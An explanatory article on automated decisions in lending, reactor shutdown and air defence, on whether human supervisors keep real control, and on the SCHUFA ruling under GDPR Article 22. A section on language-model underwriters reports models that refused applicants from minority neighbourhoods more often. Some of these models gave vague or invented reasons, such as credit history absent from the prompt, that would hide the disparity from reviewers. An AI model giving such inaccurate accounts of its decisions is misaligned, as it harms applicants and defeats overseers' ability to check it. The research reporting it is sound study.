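# Automated decisions on loans, reactor shutdowns and air defence, and whether human oversight keeps control of them

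## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make consequential decisions, including those that a person formally makes but the software settles in practice. Banks use it to refuse loans, nuclear plants use it to shut down reactors, and armed forces use it to identify aircraft and fire on them. Most of these systems have people assigned to approve decisions, monitor the system or intervene, but how much control those people have is disputed.

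Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Ariel Conn (2017) that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines." In the interview, published in the Future of Life Institute article *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, he said that AIs make over 85% of all stock trades and run power plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, traffic lights and in some cases the military's nuclear response. He gave no source for these claims. He also called all of these systems AI, though much of the software that shuts down reactors follows fixed rules and does not learn. His underlying argument is more useful than his figures. He argued that people are too slow, and can hold too few variables in mind, to control such processes in any meaningful way. His view has since hardened. In September 2026 the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) summarised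 his conclusion by saying that control of advanced AI may be impossible.

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn also interviewed, wondered what kind of decision an AI could make that humans had not in some sense delegated to it. That's a fair objection to the word "surrendered". But people can delegate a decision once, when they design a system, and leave nobody able to intervene when it acts. So the test in each case is whether a person could have changed the outcome when it mattered, and whether anyone did.

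### Rules, models and advice

A rule-based system follows conditions that its designers wrote down, such as "shut down if pressure exceeds this value". An engineer chose the quantity, the limit and the action. Anyone with the specification can work out beforehand what the system will do and check afterwards whether it did. The system goes wrong when its sensors or wiring fail, or when something happens that the engineer didn't think of.

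A learned model gets its rule from past data. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a simple kind, the statistical prediction rule. An analyst takes past cases with known outcomes, calculates which facts predicted the outcome and how strongly, and uses those weights to give each new case a probability. Neural networks have far more weights, and nobody can interpret them in the same way, but they depend on past cases just as much. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), attributes this partly to conditions that were rare in the training data.

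In practice the two kinds are often combined. *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), a popular article by Swets and his co-authors, gives the example of a graduate school that uses past data to predict applicants' first-year grades from their undergraduate marks and an aptitude test. People chose two cutoffs for the predicted grade, and the committee generally admits everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and reads the files in between.

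In the same example, the software decides some cases and only advises on the rest, but the distinction between deciding and advising is less clear than it looks. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and supervise it accordingly. That seems right, because if the person never departs from the advice, the system is in effect making the decision.

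### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop has to approve an action before it happens. For example, software recommends a loan, but no money moves until an officer signs. A human on the loop watches a system act by itself and can stop it, as a factory worker can stop an assembly robot by pressing a button. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. Most drivers would accept this in a car's airbag, which inflates without anyone's approval.

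These labels describe how a system was set up, which may differ from how it runs. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department uses a broader definition. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), the latter a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, note that the department's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons under human supervision. A human in the loop can also be effectively out of it, as when an officer signs every recommendation unread.

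Some writers add a person "over" the loop, who sets the objectives and reviews overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining all these positions according to the stakes, with individual approval only above a certain value or for vulnerable people. It also observes that someone on the loop needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, but the two are hard to tell apart.

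### False alarms and misses

Any system that answers yes or no on imperfect evidence makes two kinds of error: false alarms, when it wrongly answers yes, and misses, when it wrongly answers no. Swets and colleagues list 16 questions of this type, including "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" and questions about cancer and explosives in luggage.

The evidence is usually reduced to a score, and the answer is yes if the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an illustration from the same paper, radiologists act whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. They find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they find 95 cancers but wrongly flag 50 healthy women. Only better evidence, which makes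 the two groups overlap less, can reduce both errors.

The trade-off gets much worse when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose an air-defence system performed like the stricter of those two settings, and one aircraft in a thousand were hostile. Among 10,000 aircraft, it would flag 8 of the 10 hostile ones and 1,998 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

Where the threshold ought to sit depends on that rarity and on what each error costs. If correct answers cost nothing, the standard result is to answer "hostile" when

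P(evidence | hostile) / P(evidence | harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(hostile)] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss].

If one aircraft in a thousand is hostile and a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, treating an aircraft as hostile is justified only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft. If a false alarm leads only to a second look and does, say, a thousandth of the harm of a miss, evidence that leans even slightly towards "hostile" is enough. A threshold that makes sense for alerting an operator can therefore be far too low for launching a missile, and problems start when people treat an alert as if it had met the higher standard.

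People also become less responsive to lenient alarms. Cockpit warnings "cry wolf too often", according to *Better Decisions through Science*, and pilots may come to ignore them or respond slowly to a real emergency. The supervisor is also a detector, with their own threshold for distrusting the machine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell flawed work from sound work and its overall level of suspicion. The distinction applies to people as well, since someone who blocks more of a system's errors may just be blocking more of its decisions overall.

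### Safe states and second chances

How much an error matters depends a lot on what anyone can do next. A safe state is a condition that a system can enter when in doubt and in which little harm follows. A reactor can enter one by inserting its control rods, which stops the chain reaction, though the fuel keeps giving off heat and still needs cooling. A false alarm there mostly means lost money and electricity, which is a reason to set a low threshold for shutdown and let the machine act without asking.

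Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out this reasoning for industrial plants. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she wrote, it should be automatic. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, manual shutdown will do. When failures develop within seconds, as in her example of a pressurised water reactor, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so someone or something has to keep it stable.

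A bank can reconsider a refused loan a week later, at least in principle, though the applicant may have lost the house by then. For the bank, refusal is close to a safe state. In air defence, nobody can undo a missile strike on an airliner, and holding fire isn't safe either if the aircraft really is attacking. Any human check has to come before the launch, in whatever time there is.

### Why watching a machine is hard

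Most of Bainbridge's short paper is about the person left in the control room. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, but they usually include checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So an alarm has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

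Taking over from an automatic system is probably harder than monitoring it. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now handle the controls like a beginner. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which require more skill than average. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to act at once on an alarm has had no such preparation. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

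Bainbridge's argument about monitoring bears most directly on Yampolskiy's. People give a decision to a computer because it decides faster than they can and takes more into account. The person monitoring it therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to review it. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

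A supervisor can sometimes check a machine's decision without being able to reproduce it, so calling the task "impossible" is a little too strong as a general claim. A loan officer cannot recompute a credit score, but can notice that the salary on the payslip is ten times the salary in the file. This kind of checking works when the supervisor has some evidence that did not come through the machine, but "impossible" is about right where the screen is the only source.

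People may not use other evidence even when they have it. Complacency is paying less attention to a system that has worked so far. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. For example, an officer may approve a wrong recommendation with the contrary document on the desk, or an operator may disregard a strange noise because no alarm has sounded. Experiments have found automation bias in experienced radiologists, among others.

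Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to turn one's attention to other work when a system is reliable, so this is not just laziness. If nothing bad happens for a while, it becomes a habit. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is to tell people that the system works 99% of the time and they should just sit there. Bainbridge had concluded decades earlier that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on training.

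### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time, information, authority and skill to change an outcome. Any one can be missing even when the other three are present. Most of the examples here come from the EDPS.

People overseeing a system need enough time between its output and its effect to notice a problem, think and act. Content moderators at subcontractors for social media companies get seconds to judge each item that the software flags. Overseers also need information about both the case and the machine. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had too little information about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

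Authority is the power to reject a machine's decision and have that rejection take effect. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Polish job centres could formally override software that sorted the unemployed into three categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option"; their simplest example is a stop button that doesn't work. In a milder version, the button works but there are reasons not to press it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that stopping a system takes effort and money and can damage reputations, so a supervisor with every right to intervene may still be deterred. Skill is knowing what the output means and what to do about it. Judges in the Basque Country received a risk score for violence between partners, reportedly without enough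 training to interpret it.

Sterz and colleagues use a different division, in which a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold: causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Authority and a working control together roughly match their causal power, and information roughly matches their epistemic access. In their scheme, time pressure can undermine both, since a supervisor can hardly use an override that is available for only a split second. They deliberately leave out competence because it mostly consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. For analysing accidents, however, it is more useful to keep time and skill separate, because too little time and too little training need different fixes.

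Their list does include self-control and fitting intentions, which the other one leaves out. Supervisors lack self-control if they are exhausted, or if their job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means that the supervisor wants to prevent the harm. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff could in theory override the notices and understood enough to do so, according to the EDPS, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many went out without proper review.

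## Loan approval: how software decides who gets credit

Suppose someone applies for a $10,000 personal loan on a lender's website. They enter their income, rent and employment, and the lender's software fetches a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments. The software usually starts by applying written rules, such as that the applicant must be an adult and must not be in the middle of a bankruptcy. It can reject an application under these rules before making any prediction.

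Next, the software turns the records into features, the numbers that a model takes as its input. A common one is the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. Loans secured on a house or car also have a loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan divided by the value of the house or car. Other features count late payments or measure how much of a credit-card limit the applicant has used.

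A learned model then converts the features into an estimated probability of default, meaning failure to repay as agreed. The traditional method is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are the features, and the b's are the weights that an analyst fitted to past loans. The sum z can be any number, and the formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

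An invented model with two features might calculate a score z = −4.5 + 0.04 × (debt-to-income ratio in percent) + 0.6 × (late payments in the past two years), then use the logistic function to convert z into a probability of default. An applicant with a ratio of 40% and one late payment has z = −2.3, which gives a probability of about 9.1%. Without the late payment, z is −2.9 and the probability is about 5.2%. Real models can use thousands of features, and newer methods replace the weighted sum with calculations that are much harder to interpret, but the output is still a probability.

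### Where the cut-off comes from

Whether 9.1% is too high depends on what the lender stands to gain and lose. Let m be the lender's profit on a repaid loan and L its loss on a default, both as a share of the amount lent. The expected profit is

(1 − p) × m − p × L,

which is positive when

p < m / (m + L).

If m is 5% and L is 60%, the limit is 5/65, or about 7.7%. The late payment puts the applicant above it, so the lender would expect to lose about $90 on the $10,000 loan. Without the late payment, the lender would expect to make about $160.

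The limit is this low because one default wipes out the profit on twelve good loans. Most of the people a lender refuses near the cut-off would therefore have repaid. Out of 100 applicants with a 9.1% probability of default, about 91 would repay, but the lender turns down all 100 because the expected nine defaults would cost more than the profit on the other 91 loans. A refused applicant near the cut-off who says they would have repaid is probably right, but this doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

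A lender can also raise the limit by charging more interest. If m were 8%, the limit would be 11.8%, but a higher rate drives away some good customers and makes repayment harder for the rest. Many lenders use two cut-offs. They might automatically approve applicants below 6%, decline those above 10%, and refer everyone in between to an underwriter, a person who assesses loan applications.

### Desktop Underwriter and the "refer" outcome

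In the US mortgage market, software makes a recommendation on most applications and a person makes the final decision. The most widely used system is Desktop Underwriter, owned by Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the process. A loan officer helps the applicant with the paperwork but doesn't make the credit decision. The data go into Desktop Underwriter or a similar system, and the documents go to a separate underwriting department.

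Desktop Underwriter combines a learned statistical model of default with written eligibility rules. Fannie Mae doesn't publish the algorithm, but it lists the risk factors, which include the length of the applicant's credit history, delinquent accounts, recent credit inquiries, cash reserves, and the loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios. The list doesn't include race or neighbourhood.

Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lists four possible outcomes for a loan assessed by its Desktop Underwriter software: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. Refer with Caution is closer to a refusal than to a request for a second opinion. According to the guide's page *Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), these loans carry more risk than Fannie Mae accepts through Desktop Underwriter. If the credit report contains serious errors, Fannie Mae tells the underwriter to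 have them corrected and resubmit the application. If there isn't time to do that, or if extenuating circumstances explain the bad credit, the lender may assess the loan by hand, but must then label it as manually underwritten when selling it.

Underwriters depart from the software's recommendations fairly often. Bhutta and colleagues studied confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 that had gone through Desktop Underwriter or one of two similar systems. The software withheld a full approval from 6% of applicants, lenders denied 10%, and lenders' decisions differed from the software's recommendations in 9% of cases. These rounded figures imply that lenders turned down roughly 6.5% of all applicants after a positive recommendation and approved roughly 2.5% after a negative one, or about four in ten of those who received a negative recommendation.

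Not all of this is human judgement. Some applicants passed the software's checks but then couldn't prove their income, or an appraiser valued the house at less than they had expected. Many lenders also add stricter requirements, known as overlays, which an underwriter can apply mechanically. Still, mortgage underwriters regularly change the outcome. It helps that they have documents the software has not assessed, the authority to disagree with it, and far more time than an air-defence crew.

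### Lending without an underwriter

Upstart, a US company founded in 2012, uses machine-learning models, mostly without human underwriters, to assess consumers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. It describes more than 90% of the loans as "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". The share was 91% in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. This percentage covers only loans made, so we can't tell from it how many refusals a person reviewed. In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR, the main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone.

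Upstart's models also affect the total amount of lending. In the same quarter they approved fewer applicants and charged higher rates in response to economic data, as chief executive David Girouard explained in remarks reported in Barchart's *5 insightful analyst questions from Upstart's Q3 earnings call*. People can review the results, but these arrive slowly. In a filing covering the period to June 2026, Upstart forecast that most of its personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2024, and from the fourth quarter of 2024, would fall short of their target returns. By then even the newest of these loans were about a year and a half old. The best evidence on whether human underwriters would have done any better comes from car loans.

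### People against software

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) uses a randomised experiment to compare automated and human underwriting. One of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters, with each application having a 50% chance of going to either. Comparing an automated lender with a traditional one would be less informative, because they attract different customers. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships resulted in about 140,000 loans.

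The loans that people approved earned an average profit of 26.4%. Those that the software approved earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative improvement of 10.2%, and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. This weakens the case for the usual division of labour, in which software handles the easy cases and refers the hard ones to a person.

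Incentives seem to explain part of this. The lender required a special exception and a higher interest rate when high-risk borrowers wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so underwriters who wanted to win the business had a reason to approve risky borrowers for just under 125%, even though they had the authority and presumably the skill to refuse them. Just below that limit, the borrowers people approved had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than those the machine approved. After three years, the machine's loans in this group had a default rate 8 percentage points lower.

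The experiment measured how well each method served the lender. Borrowers may have preferred decisions made by people, who charged interest rates about 0.44 points lower on average. The experiment also compared people with software but did not test the two working together.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, did test a combination. Their 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. They relied on a platform called Credit2B, where a neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time and the software recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering that limit, with instructions to use it for private information about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. (Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.)

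The suppliers with the slider used it, and overall their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved compared with the control group. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from very obscure customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where several suppliers were competing for a customer, discretion made credit risk worse but increased sales, so the suppliers may have accepted the extra risk on purpose. The researchers followed the loans for only about two months after introducing the slider, too short a time to know how the portfolios turned out.

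Discretion helped when the supplier had information that was unavailable to the model. One supplier, for instance, had noted on the platform that a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start. Other lenders are still experimenting. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that let AI make its decisions alone from 2021 and brought loan officers back into them in mid-2023.

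### Race-blind models and unequal results

US law prohibits lenders from basing credit decisions on race or sex, so their models leave both out, but the results still differ between groups. In the mortgage data that Bhutta and colleagues examined, lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The software withheld a full approval from 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants, so the gap would have been about nine percentage points even if every lender had followed it. Most of the gap reflects differences in credit scores, debts and down payments, which may partly result from earlier discrimination.

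Among applicants with the same recommendation and similar finances, a gap of 2 points between Black and White applicants remained. Lenders were more likely to turn down a minority applicant whom the software had passed, and more likely to approve a White applicant whom it had not. The 2 points probably overstate how much lenders discriminate, because the software, which has no information on race, produced an unexplained gap of 1.5 points in a similar analysis of its recommendations. The applicants must therefore differ in ways that the data don't record, such as cash reserves. For comparison, a well-known study of Boston lending in the early 1990s by Alicia Munnell and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points.

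More accurate models may not narrow these differences. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning. They consider two mechanisms. The first is that a more flexible model can find real patterns that a weighted sum misses (perhaps heavy debts matter far more at low incomes), and those patterns may count against one group more than another. The second, which they call triangulation, is that the model can infer an applicant's race from a combination of permitted features. They expect machine learning to raise approvals in all groups, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Similarly, using data on actual lending, *Racial Disparities in the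 U.S. Mortgage Market* associates automated underwriting with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in their cost.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from 2019 from a US platform that approved and priced loans without human intervention. They reasoned that a lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on loans to different groups. By this measure, women paid too much for the risk they posed, since their loans returned 9.1% a year and loans to men returned 8.3%. Black borrowers paid too little, since their loans returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

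The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same features. The substitute overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, which would explain the pattern. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but a lender that did this would break the law.

These predictions are also rough. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the substitute model rated the defaulter as riskier about two times in three, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

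### Language models as underwriters

The models described so far predict default because they were fitted to past loans. A large language model is trained mainly to predict text, but a lender can ask it for a credit decision without training it on past loans. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models for mortgages, but they chose underwriting as a test because it is strictly regulated. They took real applications, varied the credit score and stated race, and asked the models for recommendations. The racial disparities in those recommendations were similar across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

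On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than White applicants to be approved at the same rate. With the main model, GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. Disparities also appeared when only a name or city indicated an applicant's likely race. An instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

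A more recent test makes that remedy look less dependable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. One version kept the actual neighbourhood, which had a large share of Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and the other substituted a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompts included the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents and relative income, but not the applicant's race. Three of the four models refused the first version significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications with a mostly White neighbourhood.

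Telling that model to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1 points. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York, it gave the uninformative reason "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered copies. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority areas in 7 of 15 comparisons, although the prompts contained no credit history. Credit history is an ordinary reason to refuse a mortgage, so a reviewer who didn't open the file would have no cause to question it.

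These results may not apply to the systems lenders use. The four models are tiny by 2026 standards. The prompts left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a chat format that most of the models weren't trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. They didn't test whether a human reviewer would have caught the disparities.

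### Nobody learns about wrongful refusals

Real lenders had refused all 8,373 of those applications. The test can show that a model treated two identical applicants differently, but not which answer was right, because nobody knows whether these people would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome of a loan, repaid or defaulted, and only applicants the lender approves get one.

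Lenders can more easily discover that a model has underestimated risk than that it has overestimated it. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 7.7%. If the model predicts 5% for a group whose true figure is 10%, the lender approves them, sees the defaults, and can correct the error in the next version of the model. If the model predicts 10% and the true figure is 5%, the lender refuses them all and never learns that it would have made about $175 on each $10,000 loan. A new model fitted only to the approved loans would have no direct evidence of the mistake either.

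Human reviewers, like the software, don't find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. A loan officer who overturns a refusal will eventually learn whether the borrower repays, if someone passes on the result. Officers therefore learn about the bad loans they approved but not the good ones they refused, which probably makes them more cautious than the evidence justifies. Adding human review doesn't correct this by itself.

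The lack of data on rejected applicants limits researchers too. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and still pass their profit test. In the car-loan experiment, only about 7% of applications became loans with an outcome to measure. Costello and colleagues note that most data don't reveal good loans that lenders rejected. Their slider offered a partial view, because suppliers could use it to extend more credit to customers they thought the model had undervalued. The upward adjustments were on average much larger than the downward ones.

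The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants above the cut-off and see how many default. If 10% do, as the model predicts, the lender should expect to lose 1.5% of the money, or about $150,000 on 1,000 loans of $10,000 each. A large bank could afford that, and 1,000 loans would be plenty to tell a 10% default rate from a 5% one. But the bank would be lending to people it believes are fairly likely to default, and a default harms the borrower as well. A cheaper option is to check credit bureau records to see whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. That helps somewhat, but applicants accepted by another lender are probably better risks than those everyone refused.

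## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score is itself the decision

Someone refused a loan can rarely prove that they would have repaid it, but they can ask how the lender reached its decision. A woman in Germany, called OQ in the court papers, tried this after a lender refused her a loan. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong.

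SCHUFA replied that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in broad terms, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in that group have. It would not say which factors went into her score or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

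OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that it can (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023). The ruling matters well beyond SCHUFA because almost any company that sells predictions can argue that its software only provides advice and that somebody else decides.

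### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Although the article calls this a right, the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An online lender can therefore legally make loan decisions without human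 involvement, as long as someone is available to intervene afterwards.

The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the restriction simply by having an employee approve every refusal. Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that before the ruling, companies generally thought this was enough even when the employee relied heavily on a score.

The court located the decision at an earlier stage, rather than asking what such an employee contributes. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's software did that calculation automatically, which met the "solely" condition. On the effects, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score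 leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". It concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is already an automated decision.

Under this reasoning, who signs the refusal doesn't matter. Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan, but the judgment refers only to an unnamed third party and doesn't describe what anyone there did with the score.

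The court was also worried about a gap in the law. People subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. OQ had already run into this problem when SCHUFA told her that its customers made the decisions.

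The ruling does not make credit scoring illegal, but a bureau whose scores have this much influence now needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German data protection law could provide an exception. It had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The EU court left the question to the Wiesbaden court.

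### How much influence is too much?

The court did not define "draws strongly". Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a fixed number, but not at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. The credit bureau has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but it can't know what every future customer will do with the score. Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat all credit bureau scores as decisions.

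Ruth Boardman and Nils Lölfing of the law firm Bird & Bird dispute the factual premise. They write in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that credit bureaus typically tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision on the score alone. But a contract term is weak evidence of what lenders do in practice. How often they approve people with low scores would be better evidence.

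By that measure, the ruling probably wouldn't cover the US mortgage software Desktop Underwriter and its rivals even if it applied in the US, since lenders approved about four in ten applicants who received a negative recommendation. But a refusal rate close to 100% wouldn't prove that a lender relied on the score. People with low scores tend to have missed payments and heavy debts, and a careful lender might have refused nearly all of them anyway. A lender's reliance on the score is easier to see in cases where the score and the rest of the file conflict.

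Mortgage lenders may find it fairly easy to avoid relying so heavily on the score that it counts as the decision, because they also look at salary and asset statements, according to *The Schufa verdict is moderate, immoderate, substantial*, a commentary in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung. This is harder in mass consumer lending and instalment plans in shops, where a lender may have little besides the score. Paying a person to gather more evidence also makes the least commercial sense for these loans.

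The broader objection is that nearly any influential score might now count as a decision. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority extended the reasoning to AI that pre-sorts applications or identifies suitable patients for a medical study. Boardman and Lölfing think it is an overstatement to say the ruling affects all automated decision-making services, because it covers only outputs that carry heavy weight and could significantly affect someone.

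The ruling is limited, but it would still cover many tools. Suppose software ranks 500 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 20. However well the recruiter judges those 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480. It seems reasonable to call that an automated decision, and a rule that covered only the recruiter's final choice would miss it.

### What makes a reviewer's involvement real

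A lender that wants to avoid Article 22 has to show that its staff do more than pass on the score. EU data protection authorities had already addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated, and so covered by the article, if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. A genuine reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

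*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, sets a higher standard. The person making the final decision must have the expertise and enough time to scrutinise the machine's proposal, and must be able to understand its logic and override it if necessary. Thuringia's data protection commissioner, TLfDI (2023), said more simply that a human must take the final decision on their own responsibility.

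Hamburg's requirements closely match the time, information, authority and skill that any supervisor needs. But they are the regulator's interpretation of the judgment, which contains no such list. The commissioner also acknowledges that the requirement to understand the logic conflicts with how AI works, because people can often understand and influence a model's decision-making only while it is in development. In response, the commissioner says developers must make their systems transparent, and users must learn how they work and check each case.

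Staff probably need evidence that the model lacked, such as a payslip, more than they need to understand the model. Their understanding is also hard to audit, whereas a regulator can count how often they depart from the score and read the reasons they recorded.

Even a reviewer who passes all these tests may not improve the decisions. The human underwriters at the large US car lender had real authority and used it, but their loans defaulted more often than the software's. Article 22 protects an applicant's right to have a person involved, which is a different aim from making lending more accurate.

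### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

The SCHUFA ruling made credit bureaus responsible for explaining influential scores, but it did not settle how detailed the explanations had to be. That question arose in an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

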